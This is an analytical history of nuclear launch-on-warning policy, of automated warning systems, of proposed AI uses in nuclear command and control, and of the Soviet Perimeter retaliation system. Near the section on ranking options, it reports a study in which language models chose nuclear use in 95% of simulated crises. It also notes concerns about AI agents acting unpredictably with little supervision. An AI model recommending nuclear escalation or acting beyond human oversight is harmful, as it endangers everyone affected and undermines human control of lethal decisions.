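American officials argued over launch on warning for twenty years before they wrote it into the war plan. In June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor on Eisenhower's science advisory committee, told the president that infrared sensors could detect Soviet missiles taking off, early enough to launch American missiles before the warheads arrived. He supported the capability, though he and his colleagues doubted that the satellites the Air Force wanted would work.

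Eisenhower could already react quickly with bombers without committing to an attack. Under Positive Control, a procedure he approved in 1958, bombers could take off on warning and circle near the Arctic until ordered to attack or go home, as Burr (2001) describes in *Launch on Warning*. Missiles could not be held this way after launch. The National Security Council planners who raised this difficulty in 1960 thought it essential not to fire missiles on a false warning, and they wanted a reliable network of bomb alarms so that leaders could confirm actual explosions.

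McNamara's opposition was apparently much fiercer. When the Air Force general Bernard Schriever argued for the warning satellites because they would permit launch on warning, McNamara was "furious", according to a witness who recalled the meeting later. He reportedly said that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to do without it. In August 1962 he ruled against deploying the satellites. But he gave other reasons too, including cost, and the account of his refusal to launch on warning rests on one person's memory.

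Meanwhile, missiles were becoming faster to launch. In October 1962 the Air Force secretary told Kennedy that the first twenty Minuteman missiles, once on normal alert, could all launch within thirty seconds. By 1968 Strategic Air Command planners considered "fire on warning" the best military answer to Soviet warheads exploding above the silos. They called it politically unacceptable but expected objections to weaken as sensors improved and presidential procedures became more streamlined.

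The National Security Archive's documents from the 1970s suggest that military preparation had gone further than official policy. In 1970 Paul Nitze, a veteran official on the American arms control delegation, described launch on warning as contrary to American strategy and inexcusably dangerous in a crisis. Gerard Smith, the head of the delegation, asked his Soviet counterparts whether governments should fire missiles on the basis of signals that might be wrong. The senior Soviet officer, General Ogarkov, responded by telling an American general that a military man should know the answer. Blair recalls practising launch on warning about a hundred times as a Minuteman officer between 1972 and 1974.

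Many civilian officials who disliked the idea of launching on warning still wanted Moscow to fear it. At a National Security Council meeting in 1975, Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, and senior Pentagon officials favoured leaving the Soviets unsure whether the United States would do it. When the director of the arms control agency objected that this risked accidents, Kissinger answered that command arrangements could ensure that missiles were never launched without presidential authority. The Air Force also planned to advertise the capability by firing a test missile in response to a satellite's warning, but the deputy defence secretary cancelled the test.

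Pentagon analysts wrote in a 1978 study for Carter that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes but, as a matter of policy, should not have to. They added that anyone relying on this tactic would need a way to transfer authority quickly to a surviving, well-briefed successor if the president could not be reached. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, nevertheless supported adding the option, because doubt about whether American missiles would still be in their silos might deter an attack. The option entered the war plan on 1 October 1979 as an attack by Minuteman missiles alone.

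William Odom, an Army officer on Carter's National Security Council staff, wanted the option removed. He argued that warning systems were not good enough to establish that the missile fields were under attack. The plan also aimed much of the strike at Soviet silos that would be empty by then. And if the president ordered a larger attack a few minutes later, the explosions from the first strike could destroy many of the warheads in the second. Odom's memorandum probably went no further than his boss, Zbigniew Brzezinski. During the 1980s, planners enlarged the option to include bombers and submarine missiles.

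Neither Carter nor Reagan made launch on warning the rule. Carter's 1980 nuclear directive required prepared options for it but stated that it was not American policy. Reagan's directive stated that the United States would not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner". It also required the United States to keep Soviet planners very unsure of the American response and to keep bombers ready to take off on warning.

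As a candidate in 2000, George W. Bush called the capacity to launch within minutes an unnecessary relic of the Cold War. He kept it as president, and Burr noted in 2001 that Congress had since 1996 barred the executive from taking the missiles off alert. Barack Obama told the Pentagon to reduce its reliance on launch on warning, but he also kept the posture. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, the policy has not changed since the Cold War, and the forces stand ready to launch promptly on warning of an incoming attack, provided the president authorises it.

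### Soviet and Russian practice

Outsiders know much less about Moscow's plans. According to the National Security Archive, Soviet planners around 1970 considered three options: striking first, launching on warning, and retaliating after an attack. They saw little chance of destroying the widely dispersed American forces in a first strike, and their early-warning systems were too poor for a quick launch. Waiting until after an attack would give leaders time to choose a response.

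During Carter's presidency, American intelligence reported that up to 70 per cent of the Soviet intercontinental missile force could launch in about three minutes from its normal state of readiness. That speed does not prove that the Soviet Union planned to launch on warning. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Soviet nuclear forces, points out that some Soviet missiles were designed to fire two and a half to three minutes after surviving a nuclear strike, which is useful to a government that intends to wait until it has been hit. He denies that the Soviet Union had a launch-on-warning posture. Blair thought that launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian strategy as the warning systems improved. The Archive's editors read Vladimir Putin's public remarks of October 2018 as strong evidence that Russia now plans to strike back on warning.

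If Podvig is right, the Soviet Union did not simply copy the American answer to short warning times. The selection argument predicts more imitation, although poor Soviet sensors could also explain the delay.

### Control in name only

Blair argues that other people have settled most of the decision by the time a warning reaches the president. Warning teams have judged the threat, planners have written the options, and the officer giving the briefing recommends one. Staff in the Pentagon's command centre listen to the call and begin preparing the launch order before the president has finished choosing. Blair (2018) reported in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that the briefing may shrink to 30 seconds in some high-threat situations, after which the president may face pressure to decide within six minutes. This is known as "jamming" the president.

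The argument that human control had already eroded rests on the claim that nobody expects the president to wait during an attack, even though the president is formally free to do so. General Lee Butler, who once commanded the strategic forces, said that official policy assumed the country could absorb the first wave of an attack, but that the military never accepted this in practice. Its planners built a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". The weakness of the command network adds to the pressure. Blair expected the network to collapse within hours of a first strike at most, so a president who waited might lose the ability to give any orders.

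Predelegation had eased this pressure somewhat, because the president had less reason to hurry if commanders could retaliate after the president's death. Those commanders also had to wait for confirmation that an attack had occurred, a stricter test than the president faces under launch on warning. By the same logic, Clinton gave future presidents a stronger reason to launch early when he took authority back from the generals.

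Blair also feared that an unstable president could order a nuclear war without cause and that nobody would have the time or legal power to stop it. This fits awkwardly with his complaint that human control exists in name only, because a president who could start a war this way has real control. Both complaints can be true if they concern different situations. A president who strikes first chooses the moment and may take days to decide, while one who receives a warning has minutes to decide and is given a recommendation. If so, the charge of control in name only applies to launch on warning, not to nuclear command as a whole.

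However, someone could still refuse at every stage Blair describes. An officer with advance authority could hold fire, and launch on warning still requires an order from the president. This safeguard is weaker further down the chain of command, where missile crews signed documents promising to fire without reservation. Two heads of Strategic Command have assured the public that officers would disobey an illegal order. Blair found this unconvincing because the order goes straight to the crews, and their commanders probably could not cancel it in time. The power to refuse therefore rests mainly with whoever holds launch authority and with the officers who decide whether a warning is serious enough to pass on.

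Those officers have used their judgement. By Blair's own account, even the most serious Cold War false alarms never reached the president. This is good evidence that people in the system did more than approve what the sensors reported, though it also means that no president faced the six-minute decision in its worst form. More recently, presidents have received several warnings of ambiguous threats, and none ordered a launch. But the emergency conferences in those years concerned launches or preparations by North Korea and other countries, so they are a poor guide to what a president would do if told that hundreds of Russian missiles were on their way.

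Presidents also passed up chances to erode human control further. Johnson replaced a nearly automatic response with a more flexible one, Carter and Reagan declined to commit to launch on warning, and Clinton apparently took delegated authority back. The clearest test came in 1981, when defence officials studied whether the United States could launch its forces before an attack landed. They found that even with those forces already on high alert, no combination of systems and procedures could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order in time. The attack on the command network would begin three and a half minutes after the first submarine missile left the water. The Reagan administration responded by pushing for improvements to command and communications, which might give a president longer to decide, even though the obvious way to gain speed was to stop waiting for a decision.

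## Automated warning and communications around a human decision

While presidents declined to commit themselves to launch on warning, the American military automated much of the work around the launch decision. Computers took over tracking aircraft and missiles and predicting where they would go. Wainstein and colleagues write that the aim in the late 1950s was to react faster without losing reliability, and that this often meant gambling on technology that was barely ready.

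### Computers for air defence

SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) was a computer network for defending against Soviet bombers. It began in 1953, when the Air Force hired MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to connect several radars on Cape Cod to an early computer called Whirlwind I. The laboratory's scientists converted radar sightings into digital form and stored them, so that a commander could call up a current picture of the battle and decide what to do. The Air Force first planned 46 direction centres, at an expected cost of $1.128 billion. The New York sector began operating in June 1958, and the full system, smaller than first planned, was complete in December 1961.

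The Air Force also wanted SAGE to assign targets to weapons, including the Army's anti-aircraft guns and missiles. Its interceptor crews were convinced that Army gunners shot at anything in the air. The Army refused Air Force control. In June 1956 the defence secretary, Charles Wilson, ruled that SAGE would control all air-defence weapons but would send its commands to Army batteries through the Army's own system, Missile Master. The services argued much more about which of them would be in charge than about letting a computer pick targets.

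Many air-defence weapons carried nuclear warheads, and Eisenhower had authorised commanders in advance to fire them. Automation therefore came closest to nuclear use in air defence, where a president had also delegated most freely, but officers still held the authority to fire, not the computer.

SAGE was out of date before it was finished. It could do nothing against ballistic missiles, and a few of them could have destroyed enough of its conspicuous blockhouses to cripple the defences against bombers. The Air Force wanted to put new computers in hardened underground centres but dropped the plan in March 1960, after the Pentagon objected to the cost.

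### Radars and satellites

Computers had a similar job in missile warning. They used data from the radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) to predict where any missiles would land, and displayed the results at NORAD. The first station, at Thule in Greenland, began operating on 30 September 1960. Some planners wanted to send its data straight to Strategic Air Command as well, but Air Force headquarters refused and routed the data through NORAD. This left people at NORAD between the radars and the forces that would retaliate. Within a week of the station's opening, its radar registered echoes from the moon as missiles, but the system predicted no impact points, and both commands treated the alarm as false.

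McNamara refused to deploy the Missile Defense Alarm System (MIDAS), whose infrared satellites would have flown in polar orbit and detected missiles as they rose above the atmosphere. Test launches had begun in February 1960.

The Air Force also built the network of bomb alarms that Eisenhower's planners had wanted. From February 1961 it covered 97 targets in the continental United States and the radar stations in Greenland and Alaska. Three optical sensors within 11 miles of each site would report the flash of an explosion by telegraph line. A president who waited out an attack before retaliating could have learned from the network where the bombs had fallen and how heavy the attack was. But the network depended on the public power supply, and it later had outages and false alarms.

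Three American commands now share the work of warning, according to the written answers Correll gave senators before he took over Strategic Command in 2025 (*Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*). Space Command manages the sensors, NORAD warns of attacks on North America, and Strategic Command assesses missile threats. Agahi explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) that the sensors detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, but human operators still interpret the results.

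### Why two kinds of sensor must agree

Checking infrared satellites against radar can make warnings much more reliable, even if each kind of sensor is mediocre. Suppose, for illustration, that each kind falsely showed an attack once a year, for ten minutes. If the faults were unrelated, two of them would overlap about once in 26,000 years.

Requiring both kinds of sensor to agree makes it easier to miss a real attack. If each kind had a 95% chance of detecting one, both would detect it only about 90% of the time. An enemy could also blind one of them on purpose. A machine that launched only when both reported an attack might therefore fail to retaliate, while one that launched when either did would act on every false alarm. Officers can instead weigh a single report against everything else they know.

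On Blair's timetable, the emergency conference begins at least six minutes before radar, the second sensor, can detect the missiles. Radar confirmation may change what the president decides, but it comes too late to affect whether the president is called.

The calculation also fails if the two kinds of sensor share a weak point. The same computers and displays handle data from both, and a fault there can make both appear to have detected an attack that isn't happening.

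### Carrying the order

Machines also carry the launch order, but people must act at both ends. The president chooses the plan, and the crews check the message before they turn their keys.

The unreliability of early military networks shows why that check matters. The Distant Early Warning (DEW) Line, a chain of radars across the Arctic, passed its reports south through sixteen separate companies, and at one point as much as 98% of its traffic reached NORAD garbled. A launch order damaged like that would not match the crew's codes, so the crew could not act on it. Random transmission errors are therefore much more likely to block a launch than to cause one.

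The more serious danger is a false order with valid codes, since it would pass the crew's check. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, summarises Congress's policy that AI should not change how crews and commanders validate messages from the people in command. The same provision keeps the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decision.

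### Where AI stood in 2025 and 2026

American commanders have said they want AI but have said little in public about where they would use it. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said that advanced AI and data analysis "provide decision advantage", but insisted on keeping a human decision in the loop, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025). In March 2025 he told senators that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", and that the AI would stay subordinate to human authority. He did not identify a particular system in either statement.

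General Davis, who commands the Air Force's bombers and silo missiles, told senators in *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* (Davis, 2026) that the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems the president relies on have a Cold War-era architecture.

Shanahan, who had been the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, though he expected it to happen within a decade. By the following June, Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, pointed to work on AI for the cybersecurity of American NC3, which is very different from using AI to judge whether an attack is real. They found that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating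 on planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

Agahi describes two other projects, both in development, that would come closer to that judgement. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force to filter out false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine data from satellites, radar and other intelligence sources and find connections that analysts might miss.

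The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* goes further and argues that AI is coming to "left of launch" operations, which are efforts to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off. Its main example is Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform that supports strategic decisions. Rhombus has also reportedly tracked North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. This work makes it plausible that the company's software has a nuclear role, but does not show that it is part of NC3.

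| Use | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automated detection and tracking of launches | In service, with human interpretation | Agahi |
| AI in NC3 cybersecurity | Work under way, no details given | Scharre and Depp |
| Machine learning to reject false missile tracks | In development in 2024 | Agahi |
| AI to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data | Plans announced in September 2026 | Agahi |
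| AI to speed decisions at Strategic Command | Stated intention in March 2025 | Cotton's testimony, quoted by Shanahan |
| AI to predict and prevent an enemy launch | Inferred from contracts and statements | The New Republic |

Software with a respectable accuracy rate can still be nearly useless for predicting a rare event such as an enemy's preparation to launch missiles. Rhombus's software reportedly got about 25,000 of its 32,000 predictions right in 2023, or 78%. Suppose an enemy prepared to launch on one day in a thousand, and the software was right 78% of the time both on those days and on all the others. Only about one alarm in 280 would be real. The company's figure covers all kinds of predictions, so it doesn't measure the software's accuracy on missiles specifically.

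### Where to draw the line

Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, thinks AI belongs throughout NC3 except in the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the ChinaTalk interview *Nukes and AI*, he calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong because AI could greatly improve early warning and detection. In 2021 he proposed that the White House rule out AI for nuclear decision-making, and he recalls Pentagon officials asking why anyone would want to do such a thing.

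There is a good case for his view. A programme that detects a faulty sensor, or compares a suspicious heat signature with those of known missiles, could stop a false alarm early. Human analysts may also be unable to sort all the data from modern sensors in the minutes available. If AI helped them, the president would get a better warning and still make the decision.

Shanahan objects that a ban on automated launch covers the risk that governments understand best and can most easily prohibit. He worries more about errors that start elsewhere. An intelligence tool outside NC3 might misread an image, another programme might build the misreading into its assessment, and nuclear commanders might never learn that AI had played a part. He would at least require officials to disclose any use of generative AI, such as a chatbot, in assessments that support nuclear planning. He also thinks AI agents,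 which can act across networks with little supervision, could behave unpredictably. Shanahan is warning about what could happen, not describing something that has happened in a nuclear force. He sees little risk in using AI for tasks such as warhead design.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological dangers, published *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* in September 2026. It calls for every nuclear state to conduct fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic inspections of the safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Earlier reviews could assume that equipment mostly behaved as designed and that engineers could test it adequately. The group doubts that either assumption holds for AI. It adds that developers of the most advanced models generally do not understand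 nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

### Automation bias

The main worry about relying on software is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Shanahan expects it to be worst in a crisis, when people are short of time, under stress and unsure what is happening. An officer who would normally question a strange reading might accept it because the computer has already classified it as an attack.

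People can also trust a machine too little. Wainstein and colleagues describe a test of the DEW Line between May and September 1958, in which the Air Force sent twelve of its own aircraft through the line on 73 flights. The search radars detected every flight, and operators reported 72. But the automatic alarms were false more often than they were genuine. One type of radar sometimes gave four false alarms a minute, and its operators lost confidence in it. The alarm on another type sounded about 9,750 times, and only a small share were genuine. Clouds, ice and electronic interference seem to have caused many of the false alarms.

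Making warning software more accurate could worsen automation bias, even while it reduced false alarms. The DEW Line operators could learn to doubt their alarms because the alarms were wrong every day. If a system were right for years, operators might no longer be in the habit of checking when it made its first serious error.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* is more hopeful and suggests that automation bias may become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. That is reasonable for tools that people use every day and whose mistakes they can see, but harder to apply to nuclear warning, because no officer has ever seen a large nuclear attack on the screen. Shanahan also warns that the opposite error, dismissing a machine in favour of gut instinct, could be equally disastrous.

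### What the person still decides

Even if software chose the data, ranked the options and set the pace, the president could still refuse to launch. The value of that power would depend on whether the president had any independent reason to doubt what the software reported.

McGuire's line would let AI take over the confidence rating that warning teams give by minute four, because rating a warning is not a decision to use weapons. But officers at that stage kept the Cold War's most serious false alarms from reaching the president. Replacing them would leave the president as the only person who can stop a mistaken launch. A 2022 American policy statement went further than McGuire and also required a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decision.

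Software that combines sensor data could also weaken the two-sensor rule. If one programme interprets both the satellite and radar data, a mistake in it can make them seem to agree. Keeping the two streams separate until a person has looked at each would preserve the protection but take more time.

Having a language model rank the options is a smaller change than it sounds, because planners already write them and an officer already recommends one. But a president can ask a general to explain a recommendation, and a language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. Shanahan thinks current models are too unreliable for this work, partly because two wartime uses and a few crises provide very little data on nuclear decisions. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, still wants the Pentagon to use them to understand how a conflict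 might escalate. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports a King's College London study in which language models chose nuclear use 95% of the time in simulated crises. Simulations are a poor guide to what a model would advise in a real crisis, but the result is a reason for caution about letting one rank a president's options.

Faster software could give the president more time to decide, or less. If it cut three minutes from the assessment of an attack, the president's seven minutes could become ten. But commanders might use the three minutes to launch sooner, or come to expect an answer as fast as the software's. The Nuclear Threat Initiative fears that AI could shorten the time for decisions so much that people would have to rely on AI to keep up. Whether that happens depends on procedure as well as technology, so a fail-safe review could check who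 gets the minutes the software saves. It could also check whether officers can see the original sensor data and how often they overrule the software in exercises. These exercises have limits because, as Shanahan points out, no model or simulation can reproduce the whole command system in a real crisis.

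## Perimeter, the Soviet semi-automatic retaliation system

Perimeter probably came closer than any other known nuclear command system to automating the decision to launch. The Soviet Union built it to order retaliation after an American attack had killed Soviet leaders or cut them off from their missiles. Once leaders had switched it on, sensors would look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and a few officers in a bunker could then send the launch order by rocket. Some writers use its other name, the Dead Hand, for the whole system, while others use it only for a version that would have launched with nobody in the bunker.

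### Fear of decapitation

In the second half of the 1960s, a Soviet government commission recommended riding out an attack and then retaliating (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). Hardened silos would protect the missiles, but someone still had to give the order to fire them. A few warheads on Moscow and its command posts might have left a large missile force intact but with no order to launch.

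Soviet officials took the danger of a first strike seriously. The best evidence is *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a Pentagon-sponsored study based on interviews with Soviet commanders, officials and weapons designers. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that nearly all the interviewees said they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first.

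In a December 1992 interview, two former Soviet officials discussed decapitation. Vitalii Kataev, who had dealt with the defence industry for the Communist Party's Central Committee, said the only possible target of the Pershing II was the leadership in Moscow, because it could not reach most of the Soviet missiles. The United States had begun deploying this ballistic missile in West Germany in late 1983. General Varfolomei Korobushin, the main subject of the interview, had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces. The interviewer asked him about Carter's 1980 nuclear directive, which press reports had suggested called for attacks on the Soviet leadership early in a war. Korobushin said the Dead Hand would have made the directive futile.

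But the Pershings can't have been the original reason for Perimeter. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), Blair dates the scheme to the 1970s, and Korobushin spoke of a system developed in 1977 that could order missile launches. NATO did not decide to deploy the Pershings until December 1979. They may have made the work more urgent, but Hoffman writes in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a summary of his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*, that Soviet leaders had feared decapitation since Brezhnev's day.

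Soviet planners were also copying the Americans. Korobushin described the 1977 system as similar to American flying command posts, but better. General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the chiefs of the General Staff on doctrine, told the same researchers that the United States already had rockets for sending launch orders and "we built the same type of system". The selection argument predicts this kind of imitation. But the American rockets Danilevich meant did nothing until a person pushed a button, so the Soviet Union copied a way of delivering an order.

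On 13 November 1984, the Soviet Union tested the whole chain. Blair writes that the General Staff activated the system from a simulated war room in Leningrad, and a radio station near Moscow sent the launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of missile fields in Kazakhstan and relayed the order. An SS-18 intercontinental missile then launched from its silo there toward a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence saw two launches forty minutes apart and at first thought them unremarkable. Smith writes in *Russia's Doomsday Machine was real* that the system entered service at about the same time.

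### From warning to launch

In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order until the top leadership sent what Podvig calls a preliminary command. If the early-warning system reported an attack and the General Staff's command centre accepted the report, the duty officer there would set up a conference call, almost certainly including the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send the preliminary command from terminals in their "nuclear suitcases".

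The preliminary command opened the channels that could carry a launch order and authorised a reserve command post to issue one if certain conditions were met, but it did not itself launch anything. Blair calls it a "fail deadly" message and says it contained part of the unlock codes, which the General Staff otherwise withheld from lower levels. The leaders kept the decision as long as they were alive and in contact. They would normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering retaliation, and they could choose not to retaliate.

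Sensors would detect those explosions. The witnesses' lists of what the sensors measured differ slightly, but together they include light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure. Danilevich said the seismic readings had to show that a "massive hit" had already taken place. This is a much stricter test than the one for launch on warning, because a faulty satellite or radar could not satisfy it.

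The reserve post could act only if it had also lost contact with both the political leadership and the General Staff's central command post. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, which summarises a 2009 *Wired* article by Nicholas Thompson, describes this check as an attempt to reach the leaders after the sensors had registered an attack. If the leaders answered, the decision whether to retaliate remained with them.

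Perimeter could leave the launch decision to duty officers in a bunker. In an interview quoted by Daily Kos (2009), Hoffman describes three or four of them inside a concrete globe, deep underground near a small town outside Moscow. Under their three-item checklist, they had the authority to launch if the system was switched on, they had lost all contact with the Kremlin and the commanders, and there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes.

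Their action would be the last by humans in the chain. A buried radio antenna would send the order to command rockets up to 600 miles away, which would launch automatically. Korobushin said that the command rockets' silos could withstand more than 3,400 pounds per square inch, while those of ordinary Soviet missiles withstood at least 1,400. The command rockets would fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the launch order and the unlock codes. The missiles below, including those on trucks, would then launch without help from their crews.

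Under Perimeter, people made a choice only when the leaders sent the preliminary command and when the bunker officers sent the launch order. The missile fields had no equivalent of the American silo officers, who could each refuse to turn their keys.

### How good the evidence is

Blair made the system public in the West in October 1993. He had interviewed Russians who designed and operated it, and American officials had corroborated the main details. The Independent reported at the time that other specialists thought his claim unlikely but by no means impossible. Blair was vague about the most important point, whether the people in the system had any decision to make. He wrote that a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was "totally automated", which would leave the team no decision if those procedures were its only role.

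Later accounts give the officers a larger role, and much of this comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who helped build Perimeter. He described the command procedures in a 2003 book and was a source for both Thompson and Hoffman. Podvig also cites the book for most of the steps described above. Yarynich was in an excellent position to know, but when these writers agree with one another, they are often repeating him. Blair did not name his Russian informants, so readers cannot tell from his article whether Yarynich was one of them.

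The interviews by Hines and colleagues have the opposite problem. They come from several senior people who disagreed and were recalling secret work from up to twenty years earlier. The researchers taped the Danilevich interview that deals with automatic launch, but only took notes of what Korobushin and the missile designer Viktor Surikov said. A note-taker can easily leave out a qualification attached to a word like "automatic".

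| Witness | Former position | What he said about an automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, December 1992 | Deputy chief of staff, Strategic Rocket Forces | It was in place, but would be switched on only in a crisis |
| Danilevich, December 1992 | Adviser on doctrine, General Staff | The idea existed, but was rejected as dangerous |
| Surikov, September 1993 | Deputy director of a missile research institute | He designed it, but the military turned it down and nobody built it |

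Kataev's testimony is closest to Korobushin's. The blogger Rijmenants (2010), summarising Kataev's interview, writes that the command rockets had two triggers. Leaders could fire them directly from the centre or unblock a second trigger that worked from sensors. On this account, the name Dead Hand referred only to the second trigger.

### The version without people

Surikov gave the most detailed account. He told Hines that he and his subordinates had designed a system in which seismic, light and radiation sensors would launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or out of contact. He presented it to the director of his institute and then to Oleg Baklanov, the Central Committee secretary in charge of military industry. Both approved. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, a general he trusted. This was apparently after Akhromeev became chief of the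 General Staff in September 1984.

Korobushin, who supposedly persuaded Akhromeev to reject the automatic trigger, had told Hines nine months earlier that it existed and that there was "no need for anyone to push a button". Either Korobushin or Surikov may have been wrong, or they may have been talking about different things. Korobushin was explaining to an American why an attack on the Soviet leadership would have failed, and he may have confused the automatic rockets, which certainly existed, with the decision to fire them. Or engineers may have installed a sensor trigger that the General Staff then refused to use. Surikov's insistence that nobody built it is evidence against this, but as a designer he might not have known everything that happened after the military rejected his proposal.

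Danilevich is not entirely consistent either. He first described a missile that would launch after a massive strike and signal the remaining weapons to fire. When pressed on whether the Soviet Union had tried to build a fully automatic system, he said that both countries had had such ideas, and that the Soviet one "was not developed in practice". The simplest reading is that his first answer described how the order would reach the missiles, and his second concerned who would give it.

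The Soviet documents Podvig cites are better evidence than these recollections. They show that officials in the 1980s discussed letting the reserve post issue the launch order automatically once all the conditions had been met. Leaders would have switched on this mode during a "threatening period" and told the adversary. The proposal didn't get enough support from the leadership, and according to the documents the command system never operated in this way. Podvig concludes that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, but he says nobody outside knows how much freedom the operators of the reserve post would have had.

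The 1984 test showed that a launch order could travel by rocket from a radio station near Moscow to a silo in Kazakhstan. It does not help settle whether Perimeter needed a human to start a launch, because a satellite watching the two launches could not have seen whether an officer or a sensor started them.

Nobody has produced a record of Akhromeev's reasons. Danilevich's explanation was that an automatic system could start a nuclear war by accident. "Automation is automation," he told Hines. Hoffman likewise says that Soviet planners drew up plans for a fully automatic version but dropped them because trusting a computer with the decision seemed too risky. That caution would fit the standard set for the whole command system. According to Podvig, its designers wanted the chance of an unauthorised launch to be about as low as that of a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Sensors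 that could launch the Soviet arsenal on their own would have had to meet that standard in the middle of a crisis and without a realistic test.

Danilevich also thought the automatic version unnecessary. By 1992, when he spoke, early warning and faster missiles gave several leaders enough time to confer, and mobile missiles and submarines would survive in any case. His view may have been hindsight, but it suggests that the military turned down automation partly because it had other ways to ensure it could retaliate.

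If this history is right, it poses a problem for the selection argument. The Soviet Union feared decapitation, had less warning time than the United States, and had a design that a senior party official had approved, yet it refused to remove the officers from the system. The refusal apparently depended, however, on a few people at the top of the General Staff, and a different chief and adviser might have accepted Surikov's design.

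### Whether Perimeter bought time

Yarynich and others who worked on Perimeter have defended it as a safety measure. A leader who launched immediately on an uncertain warning would start a nuclear war if the warning was false, but one who waited might die before ordering retaliation for a real attack. Perimeter reduced the risk of waiting, because a leader could send the preliminary command, wait to see whether anything exploded, and still expect the Soviet Union to retaliate if Moscow was destroyed.

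Perimeter could greatly raise how sure a leader needs to be before launching on a warning. Let *q* be the chance that the warning is real, and *r* the chance that waiting would make retaliation impossible. If the leader thinks starting a war by mistake is as bad as failing to answer a real attack, launching at once makes sense only when *q* × *r* is greater than 1 − *q*, which means *q* must be greater than 1/(1 + *r*). If *r* is 90%, the warning must seem more than about 53% likely to be real. If Perimeter cuts *r* to 10%, the threshold rises to about 91%. A leader who thinks an accidental war would be worse should require more certainty in both cases.

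Podvig says that because the preliminary command in Soviet procedure was not a launch order, leaders could send it without committing themselves to war and delay the real decision until they had positive confirmation of an attack. He thinks they might not have retaliated even after a single nuclear explosion if they believed it was an accident. Danilevich similarly said that the leaders would have met to discuss what to do, despite the official threat to answer any use of nuclear weapons with the full Soviet arsenal.

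But the Soviet Union adopted its strategy of waiting for an attack years before it had Perimeter. Perimeter made that strategy more workable, so it partly explains the patience that Podvig describes. He also gives other reasons for the strategy. In the 1970s American missiles were not accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet silos, and Soviet radars detected incoming missiles too late for a considered launch on warning.

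Korobushin's account fits the argument less well. He said his main objective had been to make it possible to launch as soon as the sensors detected an attack, and that he had achieved it. Satellites would give about 30 minutes' warning, and radar would confirm the attack about 14 minutes before the first impact. An order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site, which left more than ten minutes for a decision. If he was right, the people who built Perimeter were also making it easier to launch early, and a nervous leader could have chosen to do so. Surikov went further, saying that well-informed Soviet leaders preferred to strike first because they didn't believe their missiles and communications could survive an attack. Perimeter would not have reassured leaders much if they had so little faith in the equipment.

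The argument also assumes that enough missiles survive to retaliate. Perimeter protects the launch order but not the missiles. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said in an interview quoted by Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* that by the time Perimeter acts, "we will have little left". If a leader mainly fears losing the missiles, *r* stays high whatever happens to the chain of command, and the pressure to launch early remains.

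No publicly known crisis has tested the argument. The best-known Soviet false alarm came in September 1983, more than a year before Perimeter's end-to-end test, so the system cannot be the reason nobody launched that night.

### Keeping it secret

In a 2007 Slate article, Ron Rosenbaum recalled the complaint in the film *Dr. Strangelove* that a doomsday machine is pointless if nobody knows about it. The Soviet Union never publicly disclosed Perimeter. This secrecy made no sense if the aim was to deter the United States from a decapitation strike.

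The argument that Perimeter was a way to buy time survives this objection, because it depends on what Soviet leaders believed about their own forces, and they knew the system existed. The secrecy even gives the argument some support, since a government that wanted an irreversible public threat of the kind Schelling described would have announced its machine. Soviet officials discussed telling the adversary that automatic mode was on, a proposal close to what Lowther and McGiffin later recommended to the United States, but the Soviet leadership rejected it.

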